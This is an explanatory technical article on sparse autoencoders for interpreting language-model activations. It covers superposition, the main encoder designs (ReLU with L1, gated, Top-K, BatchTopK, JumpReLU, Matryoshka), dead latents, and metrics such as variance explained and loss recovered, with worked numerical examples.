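# Sparse and Variational Autoencoders for Reconstructing and Explaining Model Activations

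## What are activations, latents and autoencoders?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to help researchers read the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and people learn almost nothing from looking at those lists directly. The autoencoder converts one of these lists into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original from the few nonzero entries. Researchers hope that each of those entries will correspond to something a person can name, such as "this text is in Arabic". A variational autoencoder also encodes and rebuilds its input, but it adds a random draw between the two steps. Both are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs.

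### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. A six-layer model processing a ten-token sentence produces at least sixty activations, one for each token at each layer.

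Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers communicate. Each layer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back in. At any depth, the residual stream is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An MLP layer typically has four times as many internal units as the residual stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the units that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

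If the whole space of the residual stream were rotated, and every weight matrix that touches it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no particular reason to expect an individual coordinate to mean anything. The coordinates inside an MLP layer are different because a simple function acts on each one separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. These coordinates are called neurons, and they were the natural first place to look for meaning.

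### Why single neurons looked hard to read

Some neurons have an obvious meaning, such as those in image models that respond to curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so seeing it fire reveals very little about the input.

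The best-known explanation for why a single neuron responds to many unrelated things is the superposition hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Toy Models of Superposition* and tested it on very small networks. Features are properties that the model itself is thought to represent, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". According to the hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, so it responds to many unrelated features.

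Two dimensions are enough to see how this could work. Suppose a model has to keep track of three concepts (French text, dogs and court cases) using activations of only two numbers. It can place them at 120 degrees to one another:

- French: (1, 0)
- dogs: (−0.5, 0.87)
- court cases: (−0.5, −0.87)

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through this arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If French is present with strength 2 and the other concepts are absent, the activation is (2, 0). To read the concepts back, we can take the dot product of the activation with each direction, multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The results are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, leaving 2, 0 and 0, which match the original strengths.

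The scheme fails when more than one concept is present. With French at strength 2 and dogs at strength 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.87) and the same procedure returns 1.5, 0, 0, which underestimates French and misses dogs entirely. If all three concepts are present equally, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were present, so no decoding method can distinguish the two cases. The first coordinate is also negative for both dogs and court cases, so anyone inspecting it alone would find it polysemantic.

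Overlap therefore causes little error only when features are rare. If each concept appears independently on one token in a hundred, two or more of them appear together on about three tokens in ten thousand. A toy network with five features and two dimensions kept the two most important features and dropped the other three when trained on data where the features were usually present. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions.

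These results may not carry over to language models. The toy networks were tiny, and the experimenters chose the features themselves; Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they first appear. Shi and colleagues point out that even when two features are at right angles, and so do not overlap, each neuron will respond to both if the feature directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

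Bricken and colleagues describe a second way to get the same result. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model's average loss (the number that training drives down) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated inputs, even though nothing here is in superposition. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real model. Even the premise that neurons are hard to read is now disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons are much easier to read than researchers had believed.

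### The parts of an autoencoder

If the superposition hypothesis is right, finding the features requires a method that can return more directions than there are dimensions. Principal component analysis, the standard way to summarise a set of vectors, returns at most one direction per dimension, but an autoencoder can return more.

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. The encoder turns the input into an internal code, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input. Each unit of the code is called a latent, and it has a value for each input. Autoencoders were classically used for compression, with a code much narrower than the input so that it kept only the main patterns (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Sparse autoencoders usually have a code wider than the input. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained codes of up to 131,072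 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

The decoder in this line of work is about as simple as a decoder can be:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of an activation x, b is the bias vector, and zᵢ is the value of latent i on this input. The vector dᵢ is that latent's decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The set of decoder directions is the dictionary. After training, the bias and the dictionary stay fixed, and only the z values change from one input to the next.

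The encoder produces those values. In the common design, it subtracts b from the activation, takes the dot product with each latent's weights, adds a constant to each result and applies ReLU.

A small case can be done by hand. Let the dictionary be the three directions from before, let b = (1, 2), and let the encoder use the same three directions as its weights, with all the added constants at zero. Suppose the activation is x = (3.1, 2.2). Subtracting the bias leaves (2.1, 0.2). The three dot products are 2.1, about −0.88 and about −1.22, and ReLU turns these into latent values of 2.1, 0 and 0. The decoder then computes

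x̂ = (1, 2) + 2.1 × (1, 0) = (3.1, 2).

The first coordinate is exactly right and the second is off by 0.2. Using a second active latent would remove this error, since latent values of about 2.22, 0.23 and 0 reproduce the activation exactly. So even with only three latents, there is a trade-off between accuracy and the number of active latents.

### Why a wide code has to be sparse

In the same example, without a limit on active latents, many sets of latent values give the same reconstruction. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The values (2.1, 0, 0), (3.1, 1, 1) and (12.1, 10, 10) all yield (3.1, 2). Their reconstruction error is therefore identical, but they would support quite different explanations of what the activation contains. With thousands of latents and a few hundred dimensions, there are far more ways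 to change the latents without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues compare the task to inverting a very rectangular matrix, which is possible only because the solution they seek is sparse.

An autoencoder with more latents than activation coordinates can also reconstruct activations perfectly without revealing any structure in them. For example, it can copy a 512-number activation into 1,024 latents, using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part. This keeps about 512 latents active on every input, so a cap of, say, fifty active latents would rule it out.

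A more positive reason for sparsity is that any one sentence usually contains only a few concepts, as Peng and colleagues note, even though a large body of text may touch on an enormous number. Applying this to activations assumes that the model represents text in a similarly sparse way, which could be wrong for some of what it represents.

A sparse autoencoder adds a penalty or a selection rule to the plain autoencoder so that only a few latents are nonzero on each input. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution for each latent instead of a single value. The model samples each latent from its distribution, and training penalises distributions that differ from a fixed reference distribution.

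### Where the method came from

The underlying idea, sparse coding, is much older than language models. Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced it in 1996, describing each image as a combination of a few elements from a learned dictionary. Shi and colleagues also note an early application to language in 2018, when Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to split the vector of an ambiguous word into vectors for its separate senses.

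The current wave of research began soon after the toy-model paper with Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. They generated artificial activations from known directions, using twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained a one-layer sparse autoencoder on them. The decoder directions were close to the true ones, which somewhat surprised them. When they tried the method on a small language model, the results differed enough from the toy case that they could not tell whether it had worked.

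Two papers in 2023 made the approach popular. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied it mainly to the residual streams of two small models, with 512 and 1,024 dimensions. In an automated test, its latents scored as easier to describe than the original coordinates or the output of older methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained autoencoders on eight billion activations from the MLP layer of a one-layer model and studied one dictionary of 4,096 directions in detail.

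Both papers call the latents "features", and much of the literature still does. A latent is a unit of the autoencoder, whereas a feature is something the language model is supposed to represent. Using one word for both is unfortunate because it assumes that each latent matches a feature, which is an empirical question.

### Reconstructing an activation and explaining it

Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping the code sparse. Researchers also want to say what each latent stands for, and to be right that the model represents and uses that thing. Neither part of the training objective measures this directly.

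An autoencoder trained on the earlier model, which stores French, dogs and court cases at 120 degrees to each other, could learn four decoder directions instead, pointing right, left, up and down, with a bias of zero. It can reach every point in the plane with at most two of them, so its reconstruction is perfect and its code is fairly sparse. But it encodes a text about dogs at strength 2 as "left 1, up 1.73" and one about court cases as "left 1, down 1.73". The "left" latent fires for both, which is the same fault that led people to look for alternatives to neurons. Allowing only one active latent per input would expose the mistake here, but we would already have to know that the concepts never occur together, and in a real language model nobody knows how many features an activation contains.

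In Conjecture's experiments with artificial data, autoencoders with too weak a sparsity penalty reached low reconstruction error but recovered the true directions poorly. The researchers could tell because they had made the directions themselves. In a language model, the true directions are unknown. A wider dictionary provides more candidate directions, as Shi and colleagues put it, but doesn't establish that any of them belong to the model.

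Some features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues discuss evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, each occupying two dimensions, although researchers disagree about how to interpret those circles. A sparse autoencoder will still reconstruct such an activation by covering the circle with several separate directions, but a low reconstruction error does not show that those directions belong together.

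Bricken and colleagues wrote that an explanation requires more than a good fit. One should be able to describe when a latent is active and how changing its value affects the rest of the model, and the two descriptions should agree. The latents together should also account for a good part of what the layer does. The team looked for a single number that would track progress towards this, as test loss does for ordinary models, but reported that they had not found a satisfactory one.

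## How does a sparse autoencoder learn to reconstruct activations?

Training a sparse autoencoder requires a language model and a large amount of text, but no labels. The language model's weights are frozen, and it only supplies activations. The autoencoder starts with random directions and improves through many small corrections, each computed from a batch of activations.

### One training step

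Each training step starts with a batch of activations from the chosen layer, one per token. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used batches of 4,096 activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used 131,072 for most runs, because large batches are easier to spread over many processors.

Most teams then rescale the activations so they can reuse the same training settings across models and layers. *Jumping Ahead* scales the whole dataset by one constant to make the average squared length one, which preserves the activations' relative lengths. Gao and colleagues instead centre each activation and scale it to length one. The choice affects what the autoencoder learns because the loss uses squared error. If one activation is ten times as long as another and the autoencoder gets both wrong by the same proportion,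 the longer one adds a hundred times as much to the loss.

The autoencoder then encodes the activation, decodes the result into the reconstruction x̂ and computes a loss. In the original ReLU design, the encoder and the loss are

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Here W holds the encoder weights, b is the decoder's bias and c holds the added constants. The first term of the loss is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation's coordinates and the reconstruction's. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ, a number the researcher picks, times the sum of the latent values, which are never negative. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Penalising the number of active latents would be more natural, but that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training to follow.

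The three-latent example from the previous section shows what an update does. The activation was (3.1, 2.2), the reconstruction was (3.1, 2), and only the first latent was active, with a value of 2.1 and the decoder direction (1, 0). The squared error is 0.04 and, with λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.42. The gradient of the loss with respect to the active latent's decoder direction is −2 × 2.1 × (0, 0.2) = (0, −0.84). A plain gradient step of size 0.01 therefore moves that direction from (1, 0) to (1, 0.0084), tilting it slightly towards the part of the activation that the reconstruction missed. The other two latents are at zero, so they get no gradient from this input and don't change.

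In practice, training averages the gradients over the whole batch and usually applies them with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. The process then repeats on new activations. Each autoencoder in *Jumping Ahead* trained on activations from 8 billion tokens.

### Why L1 shrinks latent values

The same update also lowers the latent's value from 2.1, which is less desirable because the first coordinate of the reconstruction is already exactly right. The squared error does not push the value away from 2.1, but the penalty contributes a gradient of 0.2 that lowers it.

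To see where this ends up, suppose that an activation consists of one direction at strength 1 and that a latent has learned exactly that direction. If the latent takes the value a, the loss with λ = 0.2 is

(1 − a)² + 0.2a.

The derivative of the loss is −2(1 − a) + 0.2, which is zero at a = 0.9. The loss there is 0.19, compared with 0.20 for the perfect reconstruction at a = 1, so training settles on 0.9 instead of 1. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the same example with λ = 1, where the latent's value is one half.

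A single latent facing an input of strength s settles at s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. The penalty removes weak signals, as intended, but it also reduces every strong one by λ/2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that reconstructions from ReLU autoencoders were too small overall, and increasingly so as λ rose.

Training with L1 and scaling the latent values back up afterwards only partly fixes the reconstructions. The gated SAE team froze the encoder and decoder directions of a ReLU autoencoder and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to their own design. Gao and colleagues kept each input's set of active latents and recomputed the best values for them. The values in ReLU autoencoders rose on average, as expected if L1 had shrunk them, but the reconstructions were still worse than those from their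 Top-K design. So besides shrinking the values of good latents, L1 also seems to lead the autoencoder to learn worse directions or choose worse sets of latents.

### Why decoder directions have length one

Without a further constraint, training could also reduce the L1 penalty without making the code sparser. The reconstruction depends only on the product of a latent's value and its decoder direction, but the penalty depends on the value alone. Dividing the value by ten and making the direction ten times as long cuts the latent's penalty to a tenth, while the reconstruction and the number of active latents stay the same. Training could repeat this until the penalty was almost zero and no longer encouraged sparsity.

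The usual fix, which goes back to Bricken and colleagues, is to keep every decoder direction at length one. Gao and colleagues rescale the directions after each update and also discard the part of each gradient that points along the decoder direction, since it would only change the length. In 2024, Tom Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced another fix, which multiplies each latent's value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Shrinking the value and lengthening the direction to compensate then no longer lowers the penalty, so the lengths can vary freely.

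Designs without an L1 penalty don't have this loophole. Gao and colleagues still kept the unit-length rule for their Top-K autoencoders because it slightly lowered the error.

### Gated SAEs

A ReLU encoder does two jobs with one number: it determines whether a latent is active and how strongly. The penalty is needed for the first job and does damage in the second. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore split the encoder into a gate and a magnitude:

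gᵢ = 1 if wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ > 0, otherwise 0

mᵢ = ReLU(sᵢ wᵢ·(x − b) + c′ᵢ)

zᵢ = gᵢ mᵢ

The gate and the magnitude use the same weights wᵢ, but each has its own added constant, and the magnitude also has a positive scale sᵢ. Sharing the weights limits the extra parameters to two per latent. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate.

The gate's output jumps from 0 to 1, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient for the gate's constant. If the penalty alone trained the constant, the gates would close. The team therefore added a third term to the loss. It takes the positive part of each gate's score before the jump, decodes these scores as if they were latent values, and measures the squared error of the result. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken values cannot distort the real dictionary.

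With this loss, the reconstructions were no longer too small. Running the decoder twice increases the computation for each update by half, but it usually adds much less to total training time, because much of that time is spent producing or loading the activations.

### Top-K and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether. Their encoder uses a rule that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed in 2013:

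1. Compute a score for every latent, W(x − b).
2. Keep the k largest scores as latent values and set all the others to zero.
3. Decode, and use the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² as the main loss.
4. Pass the gradient back through the k latents that were kept.

Selecting the top k values needs no gradient. No penalty shrinks the values that are kept, so they can take whatever size gives the best reconstruction. Top-K also lets a researcher set L0, the number of active latents, directly. To get about 50 active latents, they set k = 50 instead of trying several values of λ, as they would with an L1 penalty.

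One drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, however much or little there is to represent. Gao and colleagues call this limitation of their method "likely suboptimal". Their autoencoders also became tuned to the k they trained with. Allowing slightly more latents after training reduced the error, but allowing many more increased it substantially. Adding a second loss term with four times as many latents fixed this, but made the result at the original k slightly worse. Finding the largest scores also requires a partial sort, which takes a lot of computation when there are many latents.

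*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) lets the number of active latents vary between activations. The method keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n activations, so the average is still k latents per activation. Suppose k = 2 and the batch has two tokens, with scores of (5, 4, 3, 0.2) and (1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1). Top-K keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 1 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest scores overall, which gives the first token three latents (5, 4 and 3) and the second token one (1).

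The number of active latents in the trained autoencoders ranged from one on some inputs to more than 80 on others. Many of the lowest counts came from the start-of-text marker, where there is little to represent.

With BatchTopK, whether a latent is active on one token can depend on which other tokens are in the batch. That would be unacceptable when someone wants to inspect a single sentence. After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the rule with a fixed cut-off, estimated by averaging the smallest value that BatchTopK keeps in each of several batches. The encoder people use therefore differs slightly from the one that was trained, and the number of active latents can drift away from k on text unlike the training data.

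### JumpReLU: learning a threshold

JumpReLU uses a cut-off from the start and learns a separate one for each latent. If u is the encoder's score for a latent and θ is that latent's threshold, then

JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, otherwise 0.

Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged. A gated SAE with shared weights computes an equivalent function, so the main novelty of *Jumping Ahead* lies in the training. Its loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

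loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

θ is difficult to train because, for almost any single input, a tiny change in θ leaves the same latents active with the same values. The loss therefore stays the same, and its gradient with respect to θ is zero.

The average loss over many inputs does move. Raising θ a little switches the latent off for the few inputs whose scores were just above it. Each of those inputs saves λ in penalty and pays for it in squared error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of the average loss:

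slope = (average of I where u = θ, minus λ) × p(θ), with I = 2θ d·(x − x̂)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, p(θ) is the density of scores around the threshold, and the average of I is the rate at which the error grows as inputs drop out.

Few scores in a batch will equal θ exactly, so the method uses those in a narrow window of width ε centred on θ. It sums I − λ over these scores and divides by ε times the batch size. To implement this, the code keeps the jump when computing the reconstruction but replaces it with an artificial slope when computing gradients, a general technique called a straight-through estimator.

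The case of a single latent shows why the estimate works. Suppose its direction has unit length and its score equals the true strength of the input. Just above the threshold, the reconstruction is exact, so x − x̂ and I are both zero. Just below it, the latent is off, so the whole input is missing from the reconstruction and I is about 2θ². If the window holds equally many inputs on each side, the average of I is θ², which is the squared error from dropping an input of strength θ. The slope is zero when θ² = λ, so with λ = 0.04 the threshold settles at 0.2. The autoencoder then drops weaker inputs and reconstructs an input of strength 1 as 1, with no shrinkage.

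The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because very few inputs fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide, because it includes inputs far from the threshold. The team used a width of 0.001 on normalised activations and found that this worked across different models and layers.

JumpReLU needs neither a sort nor a second pass through the decoder. But like Top-K, it tends to produce some latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens, and these are often harder to interpret. These latents made up less than 0.06 per cent of the total in the tested dictionaries, which had about 131,000 directions.

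Bussmann and colleagues also object in the BatchTopK paper that JumpReLU offers no way to set L0 in advance, so researchers have to search for the right λ. This is true of the basic loss, but *Jumping Ahead* had already reported that replacing the penalty with λ(L0/target − 1)² produced autoencoders with an L0 close to the target.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Gated, Top-K, BatchTopK and JumpReLU encoders differ in how they select active latents. Matryoshka SAEs change what the selected latents must reconstruct. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) designed them in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* to reduce absorption, in which a specialised latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs that the general one should cover.

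Their main experiment used BatchTopK on a dictionary of 65,536 directions, with nested sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The encoder runs once, and the decoder then builds five reconstructions. The smallest uses only the first 2,048 latents, and each larger one adds the next group. The loss is the sum of the five squared errors, plus a small term for dead latents.

A latent in the first group contributes to all five reconstructions and has to be useful even without the 63,488 latents in the later groups, which favours directions that help on many inputs. A latent in the last group affects only the full reconstruction, so it can specialise without making the smaller reconstructions worse.

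The five reconstructions made training take about 50 per cent longer, and the extra constraints slightly worsened the final reconstruction. The researcher must also choose the nested sizes. The method orders the latents but does not guarantee that separate runs will find the same ones, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

### Dead latents and the AuxK loss

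In the worked update, the two inactive latents received no gradient. This is harmless if they activate on other inputs, but a latent that is inactive on every input cannot improve and stays useless for the rest of training. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has gone 10 million tokens without activating. Up to 90 per cent of their latents died when they took no steps to prevent this. They also cite an Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

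Resampling, an older remedy for dead latents, periodically gives them new starting weights, but it does not always work well. In the *Jumping Ahead* comparison, gated SAEs trained with resampling and the original loss still had around 40 per cent dead latents at one layer of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B.

Gao and colleagues relied on two other measures. They started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that a latent initially responds to the same pattern that it adds to the reconstruction. They also added an auxiliary loss called AuxK:

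1. Compute what the main reconstruction missed, e = x − x̂.
2. Among the dead latents only, select those with the highest scores, typically 512 of them.
3. Decode these latents into an estimate ê of the missing part.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32.

Dead latents now receive a gradient that moves them towards whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. If one becomes useful enough to enter the main top k, it is alive again. The extra term increases computation by about 10 per cent. In the team's largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, only 7 per cent were dead.

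AuxK does not always prevent dead latents. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data and found that dead latents became more common when they allowed only about 15 active latents per input. This happened in BatchTopK SAEs, and more so in Matryoshka SAEs, even with AuxK. Most of these latents still activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution. A version of AuxK adapted to the nested groups in Matryoshka SAEs left fewer dead latents.

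### What current open collections use

Few researchers train large sets of autoencoders themselves, so the choices behind published collections affect much other research. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the main collections in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* and add their own, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, whose weights they promised to release later.

| Collection | Language models | Selection rule |
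|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Top-K |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | JumpReLU |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Top-K |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | JumpReLU with a target L0 |

So the field has not settled on one rule, though plain ReLU with L1 is absent from the list. The comparison covers only how each encoder selects latents, not whether a collection also used a nested loss, which can be combined with any of these rules.

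*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) closely follows the recipe of Gao and colleagues, with k = 50 or 100 and an AuxK weight of 1/32, and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its autoencoders. The team also filtered out extremely long activation vectors during training. In the two Qwen3 models where these were most common, many came from the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the release does not specify the exact cut-off. Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope instead leave out the tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text. Running a released autoencoder on every token may therefore give it kinds of input that were excluded from its training.

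## How are reconstructions and latents scored?

Researchers need a way to score autoencoders to choose between these collections or between two selection rules. Most papers report how closely the reconstructions match the activations, how many latents are active, and how much worse the language model predicts text when it runs on reconstructions. Computing these numbers doesn't require examining what any latent responds to, so researchers have also built tests of the latents themselves.

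### Squared error and variance explained

Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared error from the training loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

MSE = average of ‖x − x̂‖²

On its own, an MSE is hard to interpret because, like the training loss, it is larger for longer activations. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) removes this dependence. It compares the autoencoder with a very crude alternative that returns the mean activation x̄ for every input:

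FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction has a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 1, and always returning the mean activation gives 0. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained (1 − FVE), which Gao and colleagues call normalised MSE.

FVE weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Suppose a dataset has four activations: (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), and their average squared distance from it is 5. An autoencoder that gets the first coordinate right but always returns zero for the second loses all the information in the second coordinate. Its MSE is 0.5, so its FVE is 90 per cent. If the first two activations were (10, 0) and (−10, 0) instead, the autoencoder would make the same errors, but the average squared distance would be 50.5 and the FVE would rise to 99 per cent.

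### Loss recovered

A direction with little variance may still matter a lot to the language model's predictions, so researchers also test reconstructions inside the model. They run the model on ordinary text, replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. Then they measure the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

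Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use the standard way of turning this into a score:

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

Here H is the loss of the intact model, H* is the loss with reconstructions inserted, and H₀ is the loss when the activations are set to zero. If these losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 10.0, the score is 6.8 / 7.0, or about 97 per cent.

A rise of 0.2 nats in loss can make a language model substantially worse, since the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens falls by 18 per cent. When Gao and colleagues inserted the reconstructions from their largest autoencoder into GPT-4, loss recovered was 98.2 per cent, yet the resulting loss was about what they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They consider this comparison with compute a more natural measure than loss recovered.

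Loss recovered is so high here because deleting the residual stream removes almost everything the model has computed up to that layer. This makes H₀ very large, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. An MLP layer's output is only one contribution to the stream, so deleting it might raise the loss from 3.0 to just 3.5. The same rise of 0.2 nats would then give a score of 60 per cent. Loss recovered is therefore a poor way to compare autoencoders trained at different places in a model, and the plain increase in loss is easier to interpret.

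Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model assigns to the token that came next, so a reconstruction could change the other tokens' probabilities without affecting it. The KL divergence detects these changes because it compares the model's whole next-token distribution before and after the reconstruction replaces the original activations. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

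### Why comparisons hold L0 fixed

Reconstruction gets easier as L0, the average number of active latents, rises, and it becomes trivial when L0 approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. An FVE of 90 per cent is therefore much more impressive at an L0 of 30 than at an L0 of 300.

Researchers usually train each design at several values of L0 and compare the resulting curves. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering the range from 20 to 200. Many other scores vary with sparsity, so a design may score better only because its L0 is different. The ranking of designs can also depend on the range. Among their autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered below an L0 of 100, followed by Top-K and JumpReLU, with ReLU last. Between 100 and 500, most designs were about equally good.

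The autoencoders being compared also need the same dictionary size. With an unlimited dictionary, an autoencoder could give every possible activation its own decoder direction. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would be a lookup table. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues use this case to argue that a better trade-off between error and sparsity is not always an improvement.

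Two autoencoders with the same dictionary, L0 and MSE can preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a formal proof. For example, two encoders might reconstruct the activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) using a dictionary of two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first produces (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the second produces (1, 0) and (0, 2). Both use one latent per activation and have the same total squared error, but the first is more accurate on the first coordinate and the second is more accurate on the second. If one coordinate encoded a text's language and the other its sentiment, the choice of encoder would matter, but L0 and MSE would not help us choose.

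### What sparse autoencoders achieve

Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent GPT-4 autoencoder on 40 billion activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They also trained a range of smaller Top-K autoencoders on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the fraction of variance they leave unexplained, with n latents of which k are active:

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

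The first term shrinks as the dictionary size n grows, but the second does not depend on n. With k = 128, the formula gives about 34 per cent unexplained for 131,072 latents and 23 per cent for 16.8 million. An infinitely large dictionary would still leave 18 per cent. This is an extrapolation, and it holds only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions, but the formula fit much better with the constant floor than without it, which the team had not initially expected. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error at the same k.

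Massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, can inflate the share of variance explained. They can put almost all of the variance along a single direction, called the first principal component, as in the stretched example above. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Top-K autoencoders with only 14,336 latents and k = 64, trained at block 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B, explain 99.96 per cent of the variance, far more than in the earlier results. But all directions other than the first principal component together hold only about 0.11 per cent of the variance, and the autoencoders leave a third of that unexplained.

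Delisle and Tan, who ran these experiments, derive a simple correction. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, and the autoencoder reconstructs that direction almost exactly, then

FVU outside the dominant direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − w).

For GPT-2 at block 6, with 3,072 latents and k = 64, a total FVE of 99.6 per cent falls to about 86 per cent. Across the models tested, standard Top-K autoencoders left 12 to 33 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained, close to the range the GPT-4 formula gives. Gao and colleagues rescaled each activation to length one, which reduces the influence of massive activations on the score.

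Public collections differ in how much this matters. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction is typically 2.1 times the overall figure. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, the typical ratio is between 1.02 and 1.05. For *Qwen-Scope*, it is about 99 if the evaluation includes the kind of extreme activations its developers removed from training, and about 1.03 if it excludes them. A released autoencoder's FVE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it was computed on.

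Delisle and Tan also tried to improve the autoencoders themselves by removing the dominant direction from each activation before encoding and adding it back after decoding. With k still at 64, the error in the other directions fell by between 0.8 and 33.9 per cent, depending on the model, and inserting the reconstructions harmed the language model by up to 44 per cent less. This helped partly because, on tokens with massive activations, the standard autoencoders used about 63 of their 64 active latents to rebuild the dominant direction. The comparison slightly favours the new version, which carries one extra number per token, but most of the gain remained when they reduced k to 63.

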